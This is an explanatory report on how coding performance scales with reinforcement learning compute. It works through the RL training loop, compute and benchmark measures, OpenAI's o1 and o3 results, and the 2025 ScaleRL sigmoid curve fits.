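# Returns to scaling reinforcement learning compute on coding tasks

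## How reinforcement learning on code works and what is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply RL to large language models after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code. Code suits RL well because a computer can check the model's program by running it against a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such verifiable rewards with training on human preferences, where the score reflects people's subjective judgements.

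The amount of compute that companies use for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note a more than tenfold increase between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. To see whether such increases improve performance on coding tasks, researchers plot a coding score against compute. They do this in several ways, which affects how the results can be interpreted.

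### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the shortest route through a road network within two seconds. The model makes eight attempts, choosing each token with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning before the code, is called a rollout. A separate program then runs each solution on hidden tests. Two solutions pass every test and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0.

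The group's average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it gives each rollout its advantage, the amount by which it beat or missed the group: +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the six that failed. Some recipes (a recipe is the full set of training choices) also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in the method that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes:

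advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The division turns the two numbers into +1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of a passing rollout somewhat more probable and those of a failing rollout somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It limits how much any one update can gain by shifting these probabilities, so that a lucky attempt doesn't change the model too much. The reward is a single number for a rollout that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and it doesn't show which line of a failing program was wrong. This helps explain why the method needs so many rollouts.

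In practice, each training step covers many problems. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts per step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million rollouts.

If all eight attempts at the road problem pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step, although the rollouts use just as much compute. Khatri and colleagues drop such groups from the update. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, all its attempts pass on more of them, so a growing share of the compute produces no learning unless harder problems replace them.

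The reward is also only as accurate as the tests. Contest websites do not publish all of their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. Its engineers then used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that caught incorrect submissions.

The same loop works for longer tasks. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that works as an agent in a codebase, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and searches. A rollout is the full sequence of these actions. The reward depends on the final state of the code and covers correctness, brevity and engineering style. Cursor's researchers subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. They argue that when every rollout in a group is equally correct, dividing would greatly magnify small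 differences in behaviour.

### Counting the compute

RL compute is the computation used to generate rollouts, score them and update the model. Generation and updating run on graphics processors (GPUs), and in Khatri and colleagues' set-up some GPUs only generate rollouts while others only train the model. Running the tests takes no GPU memory but is slow, so DeepSeek overlapped it with generation so that it would not delay the other steps.

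Researchers commonly measure compute in four units. A step is one update of the model. A GPU-hour is one processor occupied for an hour, however efficiently the software uses it. Tokens measure the amount of text the model processes. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Of the four, only FLOPs can be compared across different chips and model sizes.

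GPU-hours and step counts are unreliable for comparing compute between training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours and the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study took 100,000, but DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, while Khatri and colleagues used the newer and much faster GB200. Runs with similar step counts can also need very different amounts of compute. The 100,000-hour run had 7,400 steps, while a run on a larger model in the same study had 7,100 steps and needed only about 50,000 GPU-hours.

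Even within one run, a late step can use far more compute than an early one, because models trained this way tend to write longer answers as training continues. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily. At step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the length and the scores jumped. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about six. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek's, a step of 512 rollouts averaging 5,000 tokens would then need roughly 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10,000 tokens the same step would need twice that, and somewhat more in practice because long texts add overhead. The end of a training curve therefore looks flatter when plotted against FLOP than when plotted against steps.

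### Logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the stretch from 1 to 10 is as wide as the stretch from 10 to 100. A score is log-linear in compute if it rises by the same number of points each time compute grows by the same factor, which makes a straight line on such an axis. Here is an invented model that gains 10 points per tenfold:

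| RL compute (units) | Pass rate | Extra compute since the row above | Points per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – |
| 10 | 40% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 90 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 900 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 9,000 | 0.0011 |

The pass rate here is 30 + 10 × log₁₀(compute), so doubling compute adds about 3 points anywhere on the line. Returns diminish steeply even though the line is straight, because each further 10 points takes ten times as much compute as the previous 10. In arguments about scaling, flattening means the stronger claim that a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points than the previous tenfold increase did. Pass rates must eventually flatten because no model can score above 100%, which the invented model would reach at ten million units. A real model may level off well below 100%, which is why Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with its own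 ceiling.

### Pass rates and ratings

The pass rate, or pass@1, is the average share of single attempts that succeed. Evaluators usually make several attempts per problem and average them to reduce the effect of luck. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula for estimating it. For each problem, generate n attempts (at least k), count the number c that pass, and compute

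pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures, and the final score is the average over problems. For the road problem, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

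The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the early OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The gap matters for RL because training could raise pass@1 without changing pass@k, just by making a model reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Cursor's researchers tracked both the average and the best of several attempts during Composer 2's training, and both rose.

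Contest performance has its own scale. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates its participants with a version of the Elo system from chess. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the formula for the chance that participant i outperforms participant j:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i)/400))

A contestant rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of beating them, or a 91% chance. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Problems are rated too, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem rated at their own level (*LiveCodeBench Pro*, 2025). Someone rated 1,600 should therefore solve about 91% of problems rated 1,200 and 9% of those rated 2,000. In November 2024, a rating of 1,603 was at the 90th percentile of Codeforces users, according to *CodeElo* (2025).

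A rating has no upper limit, so it can keep rising steadily while a pass rate flattens, even though both measure the same progress. If a model gained 200 rating points with every tenfold increase in compute, its rating would rise in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, while its pass rate on problems of any one difficulty would follow an S-curve and level off near 100%.

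Ratings also depend heavily on how evaluators estimate them. Evaluators typically work out where a model's solutions would have placed it in past contests, then find the rating that fits that rank. Zheng and colleagues point to one version of DeepSeek-R1 that was rated 2,029 in its first report and 1,530 in a later one, a gap that would mean odds of about eighteen to one between two human contestants. In their own tests, changing whether failed attempts were submitted before or after the successful one moved a model's rating by up to 394 points, and the choice of contest division moved it by up to 1,122. A difference of 100 or 200 points between models that different teams measured may mean very little.

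### The test sets

LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

SWE-bench Verified tests maintenance work rather than puzzle solving, using 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. Professional developers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, writing in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that gains had come to reflect how much a model had seen of its tasks in training.

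SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 1,865 problems from 41 codebases. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report that its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. They made 731 of the problems public.

All three are downstream benchmarks, which are tests drawn from outside the training problems. Researchers who study scaling often prefer a held-out validation set, which contains problems from the same source as the training problems that the model never trains on. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. A held-out set gives a smoother and more predictable curve, but a good score on it doesn't show that the skill carries over to other work.

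### One run or many models

The points on a curve may be successive snapshots of one model during a single training run. They then share the same pre-training and usually the same data and recipe, so RL compute is nearly the only thing that changes. If the points are different finished models, almost everything changes between them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better pre-training, new data and better tools could all have contributed to that rise alongside RL, so it can't be used to measure the return on RL compute.

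A finished model also uses compute when it answers a question. This test-time compute goes chiefly into longer reasoning or more attempts. A developer pays for training once and for test-time compute with every answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, plotted accuracy on a mathematics exam against training compute and test-time compute separately. Their effects are hard to distinguish in practice because RL tends to lengthen answers. For example, a late snapshot of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had more training than an early one and also used more tokens per test question.

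The most informative evidence would be the coding score from a single run, plotted against RL compute in FLOP (or in GPU-hours on one kind of chip), along with answer length. This would show how many points the score gains with each tenfold increase in RL compute, and whether those gains shrink as the score approaches a ceiling.

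## What the o1 and o3 results show about coding

OpenAI published the first prominent evidence on RL compute when it announced o1 in September 2024, and added more over the next seven months as it introduced o3. Newer models have overtaken both, but writing about RL scaling still tends to start from these results. OpenAI's charts plot performance against compute only for mathematics, and its coding results compare models whose compute it did not disclose.

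### The compute charts

The OpenAI announcement of o1 includes two scatter plots of pass@1 against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows compute during RL training and the other shows compute at test time. Both use the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. In both plots, pass@1 rises steadily as compute increases.

The horizontal axes give no absolute compute figures, so the charts show that accuracy rose as compute multiplied but not how much compute each dot represents. The relative distances are still informative. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's data to argue that extra training compute improves accuracy much less than extra test-time compute does. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gives a sense of the absolute scale by citing an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which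 had similar benchmark scores to o1. The estimate puts R1's reasoning training at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, though o1 could have used considerably more or less.

In its livestream for the o3 launch, OpenAI showed a longer version of the training chart, which again plots AIME accuracy and places the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The earliest o1 point has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scores about 25%. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute would probably be hopeless at the AIME. In its written announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) described "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

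Adding scores from elsewhere to these charts is risky. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted the AIME scores shown on screen: 56.7% for o1-preview (an early release of o1), 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two match the scores those models reached in September by majority vote over 64 attempts, whereas their pass@1 scores were 44.6% and 74.4%. Anyone who added the 96.7% to the original chart might therefore attribute to RL compute a gain that came from voting.

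### Codeforces ratings

OpenAI's main account of the coding results is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). Its only chart with a compute axis also shows mathematics results. The coding evidence consists of scores for successive models, beginning with ratings on the contest website Codeforces.

OpenAI estimated the ratings by simulating contests from December 2023 and 2024 in Division 1, the site's harder division. These contests were more recent than the models' training data. Each model could make ten submissions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. OpenAI then converted each model's placings among the human entrants into a rating. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each pair of neighbouring rows.

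| System | Rating | Percentile | Odds of beating the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | – |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 13 to 1 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 11 to 1 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93rd | 2.2 to 1 |
| o1-ioi, public-test filter | 2,092 | 96th | 5.2 to 1 |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th | 2.0 to 1 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2,724 | 99.8th | 19 to 1 |

GPT-4o is hard to place on any curve of this kind because it had none of o1's reasoning training, and a logarithmic axis has no zero. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute. The step from o1-preview to o1 did involve more RL, but OpenAI also trained o1, unlike o1-preview, to write and run code while it worked.

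The cleanest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, a version that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI continued RL from the o1 checkpoint, concentrating on hard programming problems, so the two models share the same pre-training and earlier RL. The rating rose from 1,673 to 1,807 before OpenAI added any method for choosing among solutions. A human contestant rated 134 points above another would finish ahead about 68% of the time.

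What this says about returns depends on how much compute the extra training took, which OpenAI did not disclose. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute would be

points per tenfold = 134 / log₁₀(RL compute of o1-ioi / RL compute of o1)

If the coding stage added 10% to o1's RL compute, the gain works out to about 3,200 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the stage doubled the compute, the figure is about 445, and if it multiplied the compute by ten, 134. The training problems also changed. OpenAI emphasised C++ programs and taught the model the IOI's submission format, so some of the gain may come from better-targeted practice rather than more of it.

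Selecting among o1-ioi's solutions raised its rating by 407 points, about three times the gain from the extra coding RL, with no further change to the model. Rejecting solutions that failed a problem's public tests added 285 of those points, and the full selection strategy added the other 122.

Between o1 and the early o3 checkpoint, the rating rose by 1,051 points. In odds, that is

10^(1,051/400) = 10^2.63 ≈ 424

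or roughly 425 to one. In a contest between two people with these ratings, the weaker one would finish ahead about once in 425 contests. The number describes head-to-head results, and it would be a mistake to read it as a 425-fold increase in the number of problems solved.

Part of o3's rating also comes from selection. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 solutions and used a learned scoring function to rank them and choose up to ten to submit. The effect can be estimated from the paper's results for all 102 problems in 12 contests. About 45% of o3's solutions were correct. Submitting ten random solutions per problem would have solved about 62 problems, while the ranked submissions solved 73. On one problem rated 2,300, only six of the 1,162 solutions were correct, yet the scoring function ranked one of them first.

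OpenAI did not publish a similar breakdown for o1. If o1's 1,673 came without this kind of ranking, the 1,051-point gap reflects both training and a better way to choose answers. The 2,214 for o1-ioi with its full selection strategy may be a fairer baseline, which would leave a gap of 510 points. Even that comparison is rough, because people designed o1-ioi's strategy by hand, while o3's scoring function was learned.

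The problem-by-problem results also show that a rating describes a model only loosely. Only 10% of o3's solutions were correct on one problem rated 1,300, while 91% were correct on another rated 2,700. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2,724 would almost never fail the first problem and have about an even chance of solving the second.

### The informatics olympiad

The IOI results help separate what a model can solve from what it can solve within a fixed number of submissions. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 600 points in total, with partial credit for subtasks, and a gold medal took about 360. Contestants had ten hours for all six problems and 50 submissions for each, and o1-ioi competed live under the same rules.

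For each subtask, OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs from o1-ioi. The model also wrote test inputs, and OpenAI's software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs. The software then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for programs that failed tests, and submitted the best candidates. The system scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 points on average.

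When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold, without a selection strategy. The extra 149 points required no additional training. The model could already produce good enough programs, but the selection strategy didn't reliably identify them.

o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. Since o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000, there must have been at least one subtask where it earned points that o1-ioi missed in all those attempts. Better reliability on problems that o1-ioi already solved occasionally can't account for that. It is some evidence that the changes between the two models added new ability, although it doesn't show that RL compute was the cause.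 This was also a later version of o3 than the one with the 2,724 rating, and OpenAI had trained it on fresher data. The two headline results for o3 therefore belong to different models.

### Software engineering tests

Contest problems are short and self-contained, so the same paper also covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. In the text, OpenAI reports gains of 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 8.6 from o1-preview to o1, and 22.8 from o1 to an early o3 checkpoint. The last gain is consistent with the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, as quoted in *o3, Oh My*, which would put o1 at 48.9%.

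The jump to o3 is the largest of the three, but the software around the model may also have changed. A language model needs a scaffold, a program that shows it the code and carries out its edits. OpenAI used an open-source scaffold called Agentless because o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files. For later tests of o3, OpenAI used an internal scaffold built for repeated editing and debugging, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The February paper doesn't make clear which scaffold the early o3 checkpoint used. If it was the internal one, some of the 22.8 points could come from better tools.

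SWE-bench Verified also has an effective ceiling below 100%. In 2026 OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code could still lose about 16 points or more, so scores may bunch together near the top for reasons unrelated to RL.

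OpenAI also tested its earlier models on HackerRank Astra, which has 65 projects in frameworks such as React and Django. Pass@1 rose by about 10 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, but by only about 3 from o1-preview to o1, which scored 63.92%. The latter step raised the Codeforces rating by 415 points and the SWE-bench Verified score by 8.6 points. The apparent return depends a good deal on the test, even for the same two models.

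### What else changed between o1 and o3

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. McAleese was in a position to know, and OpenAI's tenfold figure makes the explanation plausible. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that increases only RL compute between the two models.

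The most obvious other change is reasoning length, which by OpenAI's account also grew by about an order of magnitude. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI reported that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time, though those also depend on a model's size and how efficiently a company runs it. RL also accounts for some of the extra reasoning. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program as well and compared its answers with those of the fast program it meant to submit. OpenAI reports that this behavior, which takes extra test-time compute, emerged from RL.

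o3 also differs from o1 in tool use. OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools, including web search and Python. o1 could already run code, but o3 had more tools and used them better. The difference may matter more for SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to navigate a large codebase, than for a contest problem that fits on a page.

The training data and base model could also differ between o1 and o3. OpenAI has said little about either, except that the version of o3 it tested on the IOI problems had fresher training data. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. If these industry analysts are right, better pre-training explains little of the gap, which strengthens the case for RL. Better training problems or a better algorithm could still explain a lot. Epoch AI suggests that data and algorithms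 may have driven most of the progress in reasoning models up to that point.

Coding scores rose across several tests as OpenAI increased RL compute, and additional coding RL on a fixed checkpoint improved a contest rating. However, the results don't include a curve of coding performance against compute. Dividing o3's 1,051-point lead by its tenfold increase in compute would not isolate the return on RL, because it would attribute the effects of every other change to RL compute, including any change in how OpenAI selected answers. With only two points, the comparison also can't show whether gains had begun to flatten.

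### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI does not appear to have published such a curve since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its new flagship model, compares coding scores between models. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 37.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much smaller on the DeepSWE coding test, at 74.1% against 72.7%. OpenAI credits work on pre-training, RL and alignment together, so neither gap isolates the effect of RL.

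OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, includes a chart of how much RL compute the company allocated over time, with a sharp drop in July after it tightened security. The chart doesn't include coding scores. Other companies have disclosed more. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, reports log-linear gains over long RL runs for a model that it trained from scratch.

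## Fitting a curve with a ceiling: the 2025 ScaleRL study

In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues published RL curves with absolute compute figures and coding scores, which OpenAI's charts had lacked. They trained models on one type of processor, measured the pass rate at regular intervals, and fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate where each run would level off. One run trained on code alongside mathematics. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the researchers did the work at Meta, and the team presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

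### The training runs

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. Before RL, the researchers trained it on about 32 billion tokens to imitate written-out reasoning, so the curves start from a model that could already work through a problem at length. For RL they mainly used Polaris, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard set-up, each step covered 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768 rollouts. Each rollout could contain roughly 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of final solution.

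A standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. The team tested individual training choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then tested variants of the whole recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours each, which takes a little over eight days on 80 chips. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours.

Few organisations could afford to run every candidate recipe for that long. Picking the recipe that leads after a short run is also risky, because Khatri and colleagues found that some early leaders fall behind later. They needed a way to estimate a long run's final performance from a short run.

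### The formula

Their formula is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems at that point. The other four symbols are constants:

- R0 is the pass rate before RL begins.
- A, the asymptote, is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid, the midpoint, is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, A − R0.
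- B, the compute exponent, sets how steeply the curve climbs.

It is often easier to work with the share of the total gain that the model has made so far. If s is that share, the formula becomes

s / (1 − s) = (C / C_mid)^B

At the midpoint both sides equal 1, so the share s is 50%. Doubling the compute multiplies the right-hand side by 2^B. A doubling from the midpoint therefore raises the share from 50% to 67% if B = 1, and to 80% if B = 2.

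One plausible reason for the S-shape is that the model learns only from groups with both passes and failures. These are scarce when it fails or passes almost everything, so progress should be slow at both ends. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the formula as an approximation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a simplified model in which RL shifts probability between problem-solving strategies. Their proof covers a limited range of compute, so it doesn't guarantee that a real run will follow the curve all the way to its ceiling.

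A is the ceiling for one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems, rather than a limit on RL in general. Changing the model, recipe or problems can move it. Khatri and colleagues state the formula for a "fixed model and training data", and they use it to compare recipes and find that their ceilings differ. If all three stay the same, extra compute only brings the score closer to A, so training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling, as they put it in their conference slides.

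### Fitting the curve

Each point on the mathematics curve is the pass rate on 1,000 problems that the researchers held out from Polaris, with 16 attempts per problem. Across those 16,000 attempts, random variation in the sampled answers would typically move the score by no more than about 0.4 percentage points, so larger fluctuations would have to come from the training itself.

They then dropped all data points before about 1,500 GPU-hours. In most of the standard runs, this was roughly the first 1,000 steps, or one pass through the training problems. The score rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that pass, then follows the S-curve. Less stable recipes can also stall early for reasons unrelated to their ceiling. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. A later one left too few points to fit, and an earlier one often let in noise.

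Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once proved difficult. The three can compensate for one another, since a high ceiling with a late midpoint can pass through much the same early points as a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint. The researchers therefore used a grid search:

1. List candidate ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, which gives 71 values.
2. List 100 evenly spaced candidate midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours.
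3. For each of the 7,100 pairs, find the B that brings the curve closest to the measured points.
4. Keep the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors.

This search therefore can't return a ceiling above 80%. None of the study's ceilings comes close to that limit, but anyone who reuses the method on a stronger model would need a wider grid.

The team trained the same recipe three times to measure how much A varies by chance. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team adopted an error margin of 0.02, or two percentage points. They treat two recipes as having the same ceiling unless the fitted values differ by more than that. They give no general margin for B because its value depends on A. To compare how efficiently two recipes approach a similar ceiling, they refit both curves with the same A and see which has the higher B.

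The margin comes from three runs on mathematics and covers only variation between repeats of the same run. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong at much higher compute.

### Predicting the rest of a long run

The main test was the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used a larger batch than the standard set-up and trained only on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645 and an exponent of 1.70. They then extended the curve to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the model's later scores stayed close to it.

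This is good evidence that the run was levelling off where the formula put the ceiling, but it was a fairly easy test of forecasting. The fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours, so by the formula the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run added less than 5% of the total gain, or at most about three percentage points, so a forecast that the score would barely change would also have come close.

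Two other tests started from a similar point on the curve. The researchers fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of the 16,000-hour runs, by which point the standard ScaleRL run had made 90% of its fitted gain. They also trained a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, for 45,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to the first 16,000. Scout had made 90% of its fitted gain by 16,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 45,000. Both forecasts held up, but these three results give little evidence about whether a curve fitted to only the first half of the gain could predict the ceiling.

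That matters when applying the formula to a short run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits straight lines rather than a curve with a ceiling, because most of its RL runs stop well before they saturate.

### Why a power law did worse

Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, and Khatri and colleagues tried one here as well:

R(C) = A − D / C^B

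D is a constant, and D / C^B is the gap that remains below the ceiling. Each doubling of compute divides the gap by 2^B. On the 100,000-hour run, the two formulas gave very different ceilings:

| GPU-hours included in the fit | Sigmoid ceiling | Power-law ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |

A ceiling of 1.0 would mean that enough compute could bring the model to a perfect score, but the run levelled off near 0.65. The power law recovered the right ceiling only when the researchers restricted the fit to late points, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid was much steadier, giving a ceiling of 0.655 even when fitted to the entire run.

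The likely reason is the shape of the early data. At 1,500 GPU-hours, this run had made only about 3% of its fitted gain and had not yet reached its steepest stretch. A power law can't describe this slow start, because on a logarithmic compute axis it is steepest at the beginning and flattens from then on. To pass near both the early and later points, the fitted curve has to become almost straight, which gives it a very high ceiling that it reaches only at very large amounts of compute.

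Once compute is well past the midpoint, the two formulas are nearly the same. Write x for (C_mid / C)^B, so that the sigmoid's share of the total gain is 1 / (1 + x). When x is small, 1 / (1 + x) is close to 1 − x, and so

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (1 − x) = A − (A − R0) × C_mid^B / C^B

This is the power law, with D equal to (A − R0) × C_mid^B. When the sigmoid has reached 90% of the gain, the approximation gives 89%. At the midpoint, the sigmoid gives 50% and the approximation gives zero. Below the midpoint, the approximation is lower than the model's starting score.

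The choice between them therefore matters most when the data include the early part of the climb. If all the points come from late in a run, either formula fits well, so a good fit is not evidence for the S-shape in particular.

### The coding curve

For the joint run, Khatri and colleagues combined the Polaris mathematics problems with the DeepCoder programming problems. Luo, Tan and colleagues had assembled DeepCoder to train their own coding model, after finding that some popular problem sets were too easy for it and others had flawed or missing tests. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, the set contains about 16,000 problems from a collection called SYNTHETIC-1, 7,500 from TACO Verified and 600 from LiveCodeBench, each with at least five tests.

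The researchers measured code and mathematics separately during the run and fitted a curve to each:

| Validation problems | Ceiling (A) | Exponent (B) | Midpoint (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 GPU-hours |
| Mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 GPU-hours |

The ScaleRL study reports that both scores continued along the extrapolated curves when the run was extended. Because the two scores come from different problems, their similar ceilings don't show that the model was equally good at both subjects. The exponents are more informative because they describe how each score approaches its own ceiling.

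Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed to reach any share s of the total gain:

C = C_mid × (s / (1 − s))^(1/B)

For 90% of the gain, s / (1 − s) is 9. The code curve therefore needs 1,675 × 9^(1/1.09), or about 12,600 GPU-hours, while the mathematics curve needs 2,896 × 9^(1/2.05), or about 8,500. The same calculation gives the other rows here:

| Share of fitted gain | Code (GPU-hours) | Mathematics (GPU-hours) |
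|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,675 | 2,896 |
| 75% | 4,600 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 12,600 | 8,500 |
| 95% | 25,000 | 12,200 |
| 99% | 113,000 | 27,000 |

Up to about 5,400 GPU-hours, code has achieved a larger share of its total gain than mathematics has. Both reach 78% at that point, and mathematics is ahead from then on. Close to the ceiling, each doubling of compute removes about three-quarters of the remaining gap in mathematics but only about half in code. Going from 90% to 99% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute for code and a little over three times as much for mathematics.

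The 113,000 GPU-hours in the bottom row is more than any run in the study used. The last 1% of the code gain is at most 0.6 percentage points, well within the two-point margin on the ceiling. The GPU-hour number shows how slowly the fitted curve approaches its limit, but it is too uncertain for budgeting a training run.

The code midpoint of 1,675 GPU-hours lies just after the 1,500-hour cutoff. By the formula, the model had already made 47% of its code gain at the cutoff, compared with 21% of its mathematics gain. Almost all the points used in the code fit are therefore on the upper half of the curve, where gains slow. They contain little information about the lower half, so a power law might have fitted them about as well.

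The fitted curve for code shows diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in compute from the midpoint, to 16,750 GPU-hours, takes the model from 50% to 92% of its total gain. Another tenfold increase would take it to just over 99%, adding about a sixth as much, so the curve is flattening rather than log-linear.

### Reading the low exponent

The large gap between the exponents for code and mathematics, 1.09 and 2.05, could have causes other than RL improving code more slowly.

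One possible explanation is a wider spread of difficulty. Suppose the model learns each type of problem along a steep S-curve, but reaches the midpoint earlier for easy types than for hard ones. The average will climb gradually, even though every curve is steep. Cheng and colleagues prove a related result, that an average of such curves can never be steeper than the steepest of them. The DeepCoder problems come from three collections and could easily vary more in difficulty than the Polaris problems, but Khatri and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

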